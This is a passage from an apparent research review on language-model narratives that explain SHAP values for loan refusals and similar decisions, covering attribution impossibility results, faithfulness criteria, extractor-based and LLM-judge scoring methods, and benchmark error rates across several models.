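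Explanations also differ from one method to another. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings) between two explanations of the same prediction.

Correlated features also cause a problem when the bank retrains its model. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run may rely more on the first and the next run on the second, with equally good predictions. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that a ranking of the features by importance must then either change from one run to the next or contradict one of the models. The only way to avoid both is to declare the two features tied, which leaves the ranking incomplete. They verified the four-line proof with the proof checker Lean.

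To see how often this would affect applicants, Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models on them. For 43.2 per cent of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. The effect was milder in real data. In German Credit, an applicant's job and ownership of a telephone often swapped places in the importance ranking, but neither is among the four most important features. In the LendingClub data, no pair was unstable, because the correlated features differed clearly in importance.

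Caraker and colleagues point out that SHAP correctly computes the shares for each model. Their result matters most to an applicant who reapplies after the bank has retrained its model and finds that the main reason has changed, although the application has not. They address this by averaging the SHAP values of 25 or more models. This makes the ranking stable, but the ranking then describes a group of models, most of which were not used in the decision.

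### What a SHAP value reveals about changing the input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP values can be useless for working out what would happen if an applicant changed something. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if each feature's share depends only on that feature's own effect whenever the model adds up separate effects. SHAP has both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust it.

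The proof shows how to construct a model with any chosen share for a feature, such as +0.21 for the loan term, and any chosen behaviour close to the applicant's own value. Two models can therefore both give the loan term a share of exactly +0.21, even though the predicted risk rises with the term around 48 months in one and falls in the other. This is possible because SHAP averages over comparisons with applicants whose terms are far from 48 months. Changing the model's behaviour at those distant terms changes the share without affecting the behaviour near 48 months.

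Suppose someone invents a rule for telling from SHAP values alone whether the risk rises or falls near the applicant's value. Let the specificity be the rule's worst success rate among models where the risk rises, and the sensitivity its worst success rate among models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule recognises every rising model at least 80 per cent of the time, it must therefore recognise some falling model at most 20 per cent of the time. A weighted coin that lands on "rises" 80 per cent of the time does just as well.

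This is a worst-case result, and it requires a flexible class of models, such as neural networks. With a linear model, SHAP values do show the direction of a change. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets in experiments that used SHAP values to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output. The predictions were about as accurate as guessing. On simple tabular data, LIME and other methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case could do better. The experiments did not cover models built from decision trees, which are common in credit scoring.

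The recommended remedy is to decide exactly what to find out and then run the predictive model on altered inputs, as SimXAI does with `explain_what_if`. The theorem is a problem mainly for systems that give a language model a SHAP table and let users ask it about changes to the inputs.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, measured the mismatch on two other datasets. Metamorphic testing checks software when nobody knows the correct output. The tester specifies how the output should respond to a change in the input, then looks for violations. They mainly tested whether shifting a feature that SHAP ranks higher moves the prediction more than shifting a lower-ranked feature by the same amount.

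Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those with an error within 15 per cent of the best. This left 16 models for California Housing, which has house prices and 8 features, and 27 for Wine Quality, which has 11 correlated chemical measurements. For 50 test cases, they shifted the features one at a time and compared the resulting changes in the predictions with the SHAP rankings.

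| Test | California Housing | Wine Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between SHAP values and measured sensitivity | 0.626 | 0.290 |
| Cases where the top feature moved the prediction no more than the bottom one | 6% | 26% |
| "Irrelevant" features that still had a noticeable effect | 33% | 28% |
| Cases where the top two features' effects were out of proportion to their SHAP values | 51% | 70% |

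Random rankings would give a correlation of about zero, so SHAP carries some information about sensitivity. LIME did slightly better, at 0.711 and 0.313. Still, a narrative describing a feature as unimportant because its SHAP value is tiny would quite often be wrong about what happens when that feature changes.

Spieker and colleagues caution that a violation does not always mean that the explanation method has failed. Features can interact, a shift can produce an unrealistic case, and the results depend on the size of the shift. A more basic difficulty is that a SHAP value compares the case with a baseline, while the test measures the effect of a small shift. An applicant with a very unusual value for a feature can have a large SHAP value for it even if a further shift barely changes the prediction. Part of the gap between 0.290 and 1 may therefore arise because the test measures something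 that SHAP was not designed to measure.

### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this difficulty is general. There is agreement that a faithful explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but a list of SHAP values can be read as different claims about that behaviour: a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few that matter. Each test of faithfulness assumes one of these readings, so tests can disagree even when none is faulty.

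To bring these commitments into the open, Shanklin and colleagues write the tests in a common form, which they call the faithfulness functional:

$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu_{x,e}}\bigl[\ell_{x,e}(\omega; s)\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the case and $s$ is the predictive model's score. The symbol $\nu$ stands for the choice of comparisons, which are altered versions of the case to run the model on. The rule $\ell$ measures how far the model's response to each one supports the explanation, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines these measurements, usually by averaging them. $\Sigma$ denotes the three choices together. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in this form.

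Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, two of the eight measures, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency tests whether the prediction holds when only the features named in an explanation are kept. Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction falls when those features are removed. For example, an applicant might have both a missed payment and an overdrawn account. Either problem alone raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.60, having both adds nothing more, and a long loan term adds 0.05, for a total of 0.65.

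An explanation consisting only of the missed payment scores well on sufficiency, because that fact alone still produces a risk of 0.60. It fails on comprehensiveness, because the overdrawn account keeps the risk at 0.65 when the missed payment is removed. An explanation consisting only of the loan term scores badly on sufficiency, because the term alone produces a risk of just 0.25, but it scores better than the missed payment on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the risk by 0.05. Most people would find the missed payment a better explanation, but only the purpose of the explanation can justify that preference.

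Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the notices in which US lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, which in their illustration is a strong applicant. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice is supposed to show where the application fell short. Official guidance offers some support, since one of its examples compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. However, another example uses the average of all applicants, so the guidance gives some support to both columns in the comparison for application 412.

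They find that features that act together are a harder problem. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

| Factor | Share under the SHAP-based method | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
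| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

The method splits the 4 points equally, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the right-hand column isn't a general solution either. If either of two problems alone triggers a penalty, fixing only one changes nothing, so the ranking would give both a score of zero.

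Shanklin and colleagues leave this case open, which seems right. Their argument still allows faithfulness to be judged, because once someone has said what an explanation claims, the claim is true or false. The argument also applies mainly to the link between the predictive model and the explanation method. If SHAP returns −0.05 for savings and the narrative presents savings as a reason for the refusal, the narrative is wrong whichever comparisons are chosen.

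### True statements that leave something out

An accurate reason can still be bad advice. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the US. Their assets are above the limit and they also own a suitable home, and either fact alone rules them out. The language model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that their assets were too high. If they bring their assets under the limit and reapply, they will be refused again because of the home.

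Arunkumar V collected explanations of 420 such decisions from 20 language models. Where several independent reasons applied, the correctness of the stated reason predicted whether acting on it would work no better than guessing (AUC 0.49). A strong LLM judge (a language model that grades text) could spot the bad advice, but only when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, not whether its reasons were correct. Asking the language models to list every reason helped all the openly available models that had room to improve.

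These decisions came from fixed rules, not predictive models, but a risk threshold can have the same effect. For application 412, the loan term counted most compared with the average applicant. Shortening the term from 48 to 24 months would not be enough to get the loan, but keeping it at 48 and raising the balance above 200 DM would, because the risk would fall to 0.41, below the bank's limit. A narrative that reports all three SHAP values correctly would still direct the applicant's attention to the wrong change.

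Other omissions concern the prediction itself. The figure of 0.62 is an estimate, and a model trained on a slightly different set of past loans might have returned 0.55 or 0.70. The estimate also depends on who was in the training data, so a model trained on German borrowers in the 1970s may be unreliable for anyone else. And the application may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the cases in the training data. If the applicant is self-employed and nearly all of the bank's past borrowers were employees, the predictive model will still return 0.62, and the SHAP values will still add up to it.

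A test of response-to-tool faithfulness cannot detect these omissions, because it compares the text only with what the tool returned. If `get_prediction` returns only 0.62, "your risk is 62 per cent" passes as faithful. SimXAI has functions that describe the training data and the model's limits, but the language model calls them when a user asks, and the people who most need a warning are the least likely to ask for one. It would be safer for ordinary code to compare each application with the training data and attach any warning to the prediction. The test could then measure how often the language model leaves the warning out.

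Warnings also leave less room for other information. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that when Claude added an assurance that gender and race had played no role in a law school rejection, it mentioned fewer of the applicant's other characteristics, because the narrative had to stay within 250 words. A narrative that listed every reservation would be long, and readers might skip them all, so it makes sense to start with the warnings that could change what the reader does. A loan officer should know that a case is unlike the training data, because that is a reason to review it by hand. The usual uncertainty of a risk score matters less when the risk is far from the decision threshold.

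### Reasons that come from outside the model

Narratives can also mislead by adding claims. If a language model writes that the long loan term counted against the applicant "because a lot can go wrong in four years", the explanation implies that long loans cause people to default. SHAP values cannot support that claim because they describe only the model. Perhaps people with financial difficulties choose longer loans to keep the payments low, and would default just as often on shorter ones.

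Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked for such reasons in their prompt and call them assumptions. They treat assumptions as more or less plausible, rather than faithful or unfaithful, because the SHAP table contains nothing to check them against.

This practice has a reasonable defence. Van den Bulck and colleagues argue that a narrative differs from a list of figures in sentence form because it tells a story of causes and effects, and that such stories are easier to understand. They cite earlier work by Martens and colleagues, in which both laypeople and experts preferred narratives to SHAP output. An applicant who reads only that the term "contributed positively to the predicted risk" may not know what that means. The added reasons also connect the decision to things the applicant can recognise and dispute.

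But a preference for stories is weak evidence that they inform people correctly. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues observe that the existing surveys asked which explanations people liked and did not examine whether they were faithful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) objects more fundamentally that many plausible stories can rationalise any behaviour after the fact. If SHAP had shown that the long term lowered the risk, a language model could have explained that too, perhaps by pointing to the smaller monthly payments. Since the model could have produced a story for either result, the story gives the reader no reason to believe the one SHAP reported.

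Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues describe how a language model's explanation could hide a fault. If a SHAP table misleadingly suggested that exercise was bad for people's health, the language model would have to look for a way to interpret it. A doctor who saw the bare figure might suspect a problem with the data, but a convincing explanation could remove that suspicion. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies of a related effect, in which people often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

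The general knowledge behind these stories can also displace the facts about the predictive model. Van den Bulck and colleagues told language models that a school's risk model had not used the students' health. GPT-4o-mini still wrote to one student that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". This is reasonable as a general remark about schooling but false as an explanation of the decision, and the student could not have known which it was.

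Such stories would keep most of their benefit if the language model had to mark them as guesses. For example, it could write, "Your savings record counted slightly in your favour. This may be because some people with no known savings keep their money at another bank." The first sentence reports the SHAP value, and "may be" marks the second as speculation. The applicant still gets a story that makes an odd result easier to accept, and the loan officer can see which sentence to check against the figures.

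## Automated scoring: how a written explanation is compared with the model's output

A loan officer can check one narrative against three SHAP values by hand. A researcher comparing several language models on hundreds of narratives needs software for this, as does a bank that wants to screen every letter before sending it. Automating the check is difficult because the software must compare a table of SHAP values with prose.

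### Turning the narrative back into a table

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a second language model, the extractor, to get around this. It receives the narrative and a description of the dataset's features, but not the SHAP values, so the right answers cannot influence how it reads an ambiguous sentence. For each feature the narrative mentions, it records the rank, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction), the value, and any reason the narrative gives for the effect. Ordinary code then compares the ranks, signs and values with the table.

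Suppose a language model writes this about application 412:

> Your checking balance of 0–200 DM mattered most, then your 36-month term. Your savings also counted against you.

| Feature | Rank: narrative | Rank: SHAP | Effect: narrative | Effect: SHAP | Value: narrative | Value: application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking balance | 1 | 2 | against | against | 0–200 DM | 0–200 DM |
| Loan term | 2 | 1 | against | against | 36 months | 48 months |
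| Savings | 3 | 3 | against | in favour | not stated | none or unknown |

The code calculates rank, sign and value accuracy with the same formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n - n_\phi} \sum_{x_j \neq \phi} \delta_{x_j,\,x_j^*}$$

Here $n$ is the number of features extracted, $x_j$ is what the extractor found for feature $j$, and $x_j^*$ is the correct entry. The symbol $\delta$ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. An entry of $\phi$ means that the quantity is missing from the narrative, and $n_\phi$ is the number of such entries. Only savings has the right rank, so rank accuracy is 1/3. Two of the three signs are right, so sign accuracy is 2/3. The narrative includes two values and one is right, so value accuracy is 1/2.

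He and Martens changed the treatment of gaps in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. They count an unstated value as correct and always divide by the full number of features:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_j = \phi \\ \delta_{x_j,\,x_j^*} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With this formula, the same narrative has a value accuracy of 2/3. Either formula is defensible, because the prompts let the language model choose which values to mention, but their results can differ greatly. If a narrative states no values, the second formula gives it a perfect score, while the first gives no score because it would have to divide by zero.

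Rank accuracy has a similar problem. When two features swap places, both ranks are wrong, so one swap lowers the score to 1/3 if the narrative covers three features, as in Van den Bulck and colleagues' paper, and to 1/2 if it covers four, as in the two earlier papers. Van den Bulck and colleagues also count any other facts the narrative mentions about the applicant towards value accuracy. A score of 0.9 can therefore reflect different numbers of mistakes in different papers, even before allowing for differences in datasets and extractors.

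Averaging accuracy over features also makes narratives look better than they would to the people who receive them. He and Martens started from 100 narratives with average rank, sign and value accuracies of 0.900, 0.958 and 0.990, yet 31 of them contained at least one error. Each applicant gets one letter, so the share of letters with an error is more useful to a bank than these averages.

### When the extractor misreads

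These scores are only as accurate as the extractor. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested their extractor, GPT-4o, in two ways. First, they shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating 60 narratives, so that every narrative would contradict the true table. The extractor's output revealed errors in all 60. This is reassuring, but a shuffled table usually produces several errors at once, and the code needed to find only one to flag the narrative. A narrative whose only error was the sign for savings would have been a harder test.

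The second test used 60 narratives that members of the research team had written. The method flagged eight. Seven of these contained real mistakes or wording too ambiguous to settle a rank or sign, which suggests that people find the task harder than it looks. The eighth was a false alarm. The team assumed the 52 unflagged narratives were correct, and so reports one false alarm in 53.

Van den Bulck and colleagues checked their extractor more directly, comparing 100 of its extractions with the narratives by hand. Ninety-four were entirely correct. Each extraction contains about nine ranks, signs and values, so the error rate per item was below 1 per cent. They chose an extractor from a company whose models had written none of the narratives, because language models tend to favour text from their own family.

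An extractor this accurate can show that one language model reverses signs far more often than another, but it is less suited to comparing two models that both make few errors. If only 3 per cent of a model's narratives contain an error and the extractor misreads 6 per cent, many of the reported errors will be extraction mistakes.

He and Martens ran into this when they read the narratives that still had reported errors after revision. In some, the extractor had misread the text, often because the wording was vague. One narrative about a football match said that possession "only slightly" improved the team's chances and that shots on goal gave them a "minor" boost. The features appeared in the right order, but these words don't show which mattered more. He and Martens call such narratives "arguably" faithful. A human reader might be just as unsure, so it seems reasonable to treat some of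 these cases as faults in the writing.

Different extractors also gave the same 100 narratives different scores, most noticeably for rank. He and Martens therefore had five language models extract the information independently and took a majority vote. Voting removes misreadings that only one or two models make, though not those that most of them share.

They did not check for errors the extractor had missed, because that would have meant reading every unflagged narrative. Instead, they relied on the 60 shuffled narratives, in which the extractor had missed none. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite the same result, so there is less evidence on missed errors than the number of papers suggests.

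### Asking a language model for a grade

The extractor only transcribes, and code does the scoring. The alternative is to give a language model both the SHAP values and the narrative and ask it to grade the narrative. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to grade accuracy, completeness and fluency, and a formula to grade conciseness. Each of the four is weighted to be worth up to 4 points.

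| Quality | Grade | Weight | The narrative about application 412 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 if everything stated is correct, otherwise 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Completeness | 2 if it includes every feature, value and direction; 1 if it includes every feature but not all of the rest; 0 if a feature is missing | 2 | 1 |
| Fluency | 0 to 4, for resemblance to sample narratives that the user supplies | 1 | up to 4 |
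| Conciseness | 0 to 4, for few words per feature | 1 | 4, if the limit is at least 6 words per feature |

The narrative has the wrong order, a wrong value and a wrong sign, but could still earn 10 points out of 16. A correct and complete letter that was twice the desired length and in the wrong style would earn 8. Similarly, in the experiments, GPT-4o's narratives written without samples got full marks for accuracy and completeness but a total of 11.3. When the prompt included one handwritten sample, accuracy fell to 3.3 out of 4 while the total rose to 14.2. Zytek and colleagues let users change the weights and reject narratives below a chosen score. For a refused loan, it would be safer to make accuracy a requirement that fluency cannot offset.

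The accuracy grader agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 test narratives. It caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones and wrongly rejected one of the 34 accurate ones. However, Zytek and colleagues had adjusted its prompt on these same 50 narratives until agreement reached at least 95 per cent, so it could perform worse on new narratives. With the original prompt, the grader regularly missed a reversed direction if the numbers were right, which is the error in the sentence about savings.

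Two datasets exposed other weaknesses. In one, an explanation showed that a mushroom's lack of odour and its broad gills had both raised the predicted risk that it was poisonous. The narrative reported this correctly, but the grader, GPT-4o, gave it 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o was being cautious about poisonous mushrooms. Another possibility is that it judged the claim by what it had learned about mushrooms in training instead of by the SHAP values. If so, a grader could have the same tendency that produces plausible falsehoods in narratives.

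In the other dataset, about malicious PDF files, every narrative from the two best settings received 0 for accuracy. Zytek and colleagues suspect that words such as "larger" were the cause, because the grader had no information about typical file size and could not verify them. Under a strict definition of response-to-tool faithfulness, marking these words down is defensible, since nothing in the grader's input supported the comparison. Giving the averages to both the writer and the grader would fix this.

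### Judges with a general rubric

A rubric can also include broader judgements on a scale. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, used two LLM judges to score 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. The judges gave marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to laypeople, relevance to experts and helpfulness. The scoring method, G-Eval, averages the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a mark of 4 and 0.4 to a mark of 5, the score is 4.4.

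The rubric defined accuracy as faithfulness to the SHAP or LIME values. Explanations written from SHAP values scored 4.53 on average, and explanations written without SHAP or LIME values scored 4.49. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that language models accurately report whatever information they receive. That may be so, but it also means a high score is not evidence that an explanation describes how the predictive model works. Without SHAP or LIME values, the writer could give the forecast, the inputs and some sensible remarks about heating in winter, and the judges had no information that would contradict them.

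Lukassen and colleagues list known biases of LLM judges, such as preferring longer texts and texts written by models from the judge's own family. They limited the explanations to 200 words and averaged the two judges' scores. However, one of the judges, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the explanations with the highest overall scores. Lukassen and colleagues did not compare the judges with human raters. They report that in earlier work on other kinds of text, G-Eval's correlation with human judgements was 0.514, which is moderate.

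*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings with people's. GPT-5.4 rated the outputs of SHAP, LIME and three other explanation methods, not narratives, on eight qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Then 48 people rated some of the same outputs, all for a single case about whether a telephone customer would leave. Across 32 average ratings (four text explanations, each rated on eight qualities), the rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and the people was 0.693.

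Much of this agreement could come from differences between the qualities rather than between the explanations. If both GPT-5.4 and the people give high marks for clarity and low marks for revealing the model's inner workings, the correlation will be high even if they disagree about which explanation is better. For single qualities, the correlations ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability (how far the explanation helps someone take the right next step). Each correlation is based on only four explanations, and a random ranking of four items has a 1 in 24 chance of matching another perfectly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues therefore call these patterns exploratory.

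GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with people's, but people are a poor standard here. Neither could run the predictive model, so they could agree only on which explanations looked faithful. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues therefore also compared the faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME with measurements on the predictive models. One measurement was how much the output changed when the features an explanation ranked highest were removed. Its correlation with the ratings was −0.127, so explanations that did better on this test did not tend to get higher faithfulness ratings.

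The ratings did correlate (0.749) with stability, meaning how little the ranking of the features changes when the input changes slightly. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME, since SHAP was both more stable and rated higher. The prompt identified which method had produced each explanation, and the choice of method accounted for an estimated 87 per cent of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. GPT-5.4's ratings may have reflected SHAP's reputation as much as the explanations themselves.

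### Similarity and perplexity

Some scores involve no grading. One measures how closely a narrative resembles a human-written one about the same case. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical texts. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues compared their 60 human narratives with 60 by GPT-4o. For 42 of the human narratives, the closest match was the GPT-4o narrative about the same case. With BLEURT, an older learned measure of similarity, this was true for 29.

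However, matching a narrative to the right case is much easier than detecting an error in it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then reversed the order of importance and flipped every sign in the SHAP tables before GPT-4o wrote its narratives. The average cosine similarity fell by at most 0.011, from about 0.93. The two texts still named the same features and told the same kind of story, which evidently affects the score far more than whether the story is true. The method also needs a human-written narrative for each case, and Zytek and colleagues point out that a system in use won't have one.

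Perplexity was supposed to test the reasons that a narrative adds to the SHAP values. It measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

$$\text{PPL} = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i \right)^{-1/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of words or word fragments, and $p_i$ is the probability that the language model assigns to the $i$th one given those before it. If a text has three fragments with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. Less probable wording has a higher perplexity. For a small version of Llama 3, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", so the measure seemed able to detect unreasonable claims.

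Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues first edited 47 reasons from the narratives by hand to make them less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell slightly for the other five. They then measured the perplexity of the narratives written from the reversed SHAP tables, where the language models had to justify, for example, the claim that scoring goals hurts a football team's chances of an award. Perplexity should have risen again, but it did not rise consistently, and it fell for two of the four language models.

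The hand-edited sentences bluntly reversed the originals, but a language model explaining an odd result produces the most natural-sounding justification it can, and natural-sounding text gets a low perplexity. He and Martens repeated the test on their own narratives, found only negligible differences that they could not interpret, and dropped the measure.

Even a version that worked would have been risky for this purpose, because a bank that filtered its letters by perplexity could remove accurate reports of unusual model behaviour. "A lack of savings makes default more likely" is conventional wisdom and should have a low perplexity. The true statement about application 412, that the savings record lowered the predicted risk, is surprising and should have a higher one.

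### Predicting the model from the text

Another approach tests whether a reader can learn anything about the model from the text. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) applies this test to descriptions of how two predictive models differ. Such descriptions could help someone choose between two models with almost the same accuracy. One language model receives a sample of cases with both models' predictions and describes the differences. A second language model, the evaluator, then receives the description, new cases and one model's predictions for them, and tries to infer the other model's predictions. If the description is informative, the evaluator should infer them accurately.

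The headline result is an accuracy of up to 80 per cent for pairs of models that disagree on 20 to 25 per cent of cases. An evaluator that ignored the description and copied the predictions it was shown would be right 75 to 80 per cent of the time, so the separate figures for cases where the models agree and cases where they disagree are more useful.

In one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the descriptions for pairs of decision trees trained on data about blood donors. The evaluator was right in 83 per cent of the cases where the trees agreed and 70 per cent of those where they disagreed. There were only two possible outcomes, so it departed from the prediction it was shown in 17 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second. It therefore identified fairly well where the trees differed, although its overall accuracy of about 80 per cent was little or no better than it would have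 achieved by copying the prediction it was shown. When Doda and colleagues gave Gemini the trees' rules as well as their predictions, the evaluator's accuracy rose to 94 per cent where the trees agreed and 75 per cent where they disagreed.

Lukassen and colleagues' *Quality Without Usefulness* reports a similar test on explanations of a single model. LLM judges predicted whether the model's output would be higher, lower or similar in an altered case. They were right 57.9 per cent of the time when given a narrative and the SHAP values, and 53.3 per cent when given the SHAP values alone. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped heavily, so the narrative may not have helped. Always answering "higher" would have been right in 28 of the 60 cases, or 46.7 per cent.

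Such tests come closer to measuring what the applicant needs, because their results depend on the explanation method as well as the wording. But they are poor at locating faults, since a wrong prediction could come from a reversed sign, a SHAP value that is a poor guide to the effect of changing the input, or the evaluator's own reasoning. Kim and colleagues found that an evaluator can also guess what a credit model will do without learning anything from the text. The extraction method is much more useful for finding and correcting a false sentence.

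### What a perfect score leaves unchecked

A narrative that said only "The length of your loan, 48 months, counted most against you" would score 100 per cent for rank, sign and value with the first formula, because the code marks only what the narrative mentions. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore measure coverage separately, as the share of the top three features that appear in the narrative. They also record how many of the remaining features it mentions, but do not count omitting them as an error. Their credit model uses 17 features, so a narrative can omit 14 and still count as complete, even if several of the 14 together had a larger effect than the third-ranked feature.

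The extractor also ignores the size of an effect. "Your savings counted heavily in your favour" has the right sign, and would have the right rank if the narrative mentioned savings last, but the effect is small (−0.05). The extractor doesn't check comparisons either, so if a narrative describes a 48-month term as typical of approved applicants, the code checks only the 48. It also misses invented causes. The language model could add that long loans are a sign of poor planning, and all three accuracies would stay the same.

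Two narratives with identical scores can also differ in tone. Van den Bulck and colleagues measure this with a published list of 2,006 positive and 4,783 negative English words:

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{pos}} - n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}$$

A narrative with six positive and four negative words scores 0.2. The measure is crude because it also counts words that come from the subject of the task. German Credit narratives use the word "risk", which is on the negative list, 2.4 times on average, while "commitment" and "stability" make narratives about employees look positive. Van den Bulck and colleagues therefore compare tone only within a dataset. The narratives scored positive on average, although every one explained an unfavourable decision.

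Finally, the extraction method cannot show whether the SHAP table is right, and a different table can change the score. The narrative about application 412 has a rank accuracy of 1/3 when SHAP values are measured from the average applicant, but 1 when they are measured from the single approved applicant in the earlier example. The values in that example rank the balance first, the term second and savings last.

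## Benchmark results: what language models misstate, for whom, and how far checking corrects it

In late October 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues had five language models explain 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four public datasets, and scored the narratives with the extraction method. For each dataset, a predictive model built from many decision trees estimated each person's risk, and anyone above a threshold received the unfavourable decision.

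| Dataset | Predicted risk | Decision to explain |
|---|---|---|
| German Credit | being a bad credit risk | loan refused |
| Saudi HR, a survey of private-sector employees | leaving the company | promotion refused |
| Student Performance, from two Portuguese schools | failing the final year | compulsory remedial classes |
| Law School, from a US study of law students | failing the bar exam | admission refused |

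Lenders do refuse loans on the basis of such predictions. The other three decisions are hypothetical.

The predictive models did not use protected attributes, which are characteristics such as sex, age, race or health that the law restricts as grounds for a decision. One version of the prompt gave the language models the person's protected attributes, and another withheld them. A third changed a single attribute, such as sex from female to male, and kept the rest of the record the same. Every prompt stated that the predictive model had not used these attributes.

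### Accurate values, reversed directions

With the true attributes disclosed, the language models scored as follows. The first three columns of figures cover all four datasets.

| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, German Credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
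| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

All five models usually copied the person's details correctly, and only Ministral 14B ever misstated the predicted risk. They were much less accurate about whether a feature had raised or lowered that risk. In 86 per cent of these errors, the model presented a feature that had lowered the risk as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Ministral 14B, made this mistake with more than half of the features that had lowered the risk, and Claude made it with 3 per cent.

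The small models' sign accuracy is less impressive than it looks. These figures imply that very roughly 40 per cent of the top-three features had lowered the risk. A program that labelled every feature as raising the risk would have scored around 60 per cent, not far below GPT-4o-mini's 71.2.

In 82 per cent of rank errors, the narrative gave the right three features in the wrong order. Swapping two features makes two of a narrative's three ranks wrong, so if all of Claude's rank errors were swaps, about one narrative in nine would have the order wrong. On German Credit, where Claude's rank accuracy was only 84.0 per cent, the share would be about one in four.

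German Credit also had the lowest average sign accuracy, mainly because three of its favourable entries sound unfavourable: no checking account, no or unknown savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o-mini never described these correctly, so it would presumably have sent the applicant in application 412 the false sentence about savings. Claude and GPT-4.1 were correct 80 to 94 per cent of the time.

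None of the five is among the strongest models now available. The GPT-4o-mini version dates from July 2024 and the GPT-4.1 version from April 2025, and Van den Bulck and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to check their paper. Claude's row is therefore the best guide to what a new system could achieve. The lower rows still matter because small models are cheap, and a bank can run those with openly available weights, such as Ministral 14B, on its own computers.

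### Expectations that override the SHAP table

These errors do not come from an inability to copy a table. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the features of LendingClub loans in order of importance, and asked for the same order back as a bare list. The only mistake in 3,000 lists was in a feature name, where Claude changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months".

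They then withheld the order and asked the language models for the four most important features. On average, the language models named between 6 and 23 per cent of the right ones, depending on the language model and the predictive model. Choosing four of the 24 features at random would get 17 per cent, so general knowledge about lending was almost useless for identifying what mattered to these predictive models. Showing the language models two worked examples raised the share to between 18 and 52 per cent.

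Writing a narrative combines the two tasks. The language model has the table, but it also has to explain convincingly why each feature mattered, which requires general knowledge. When that knowledge conflicts with the table, the model sometimes follows it instead of the table.

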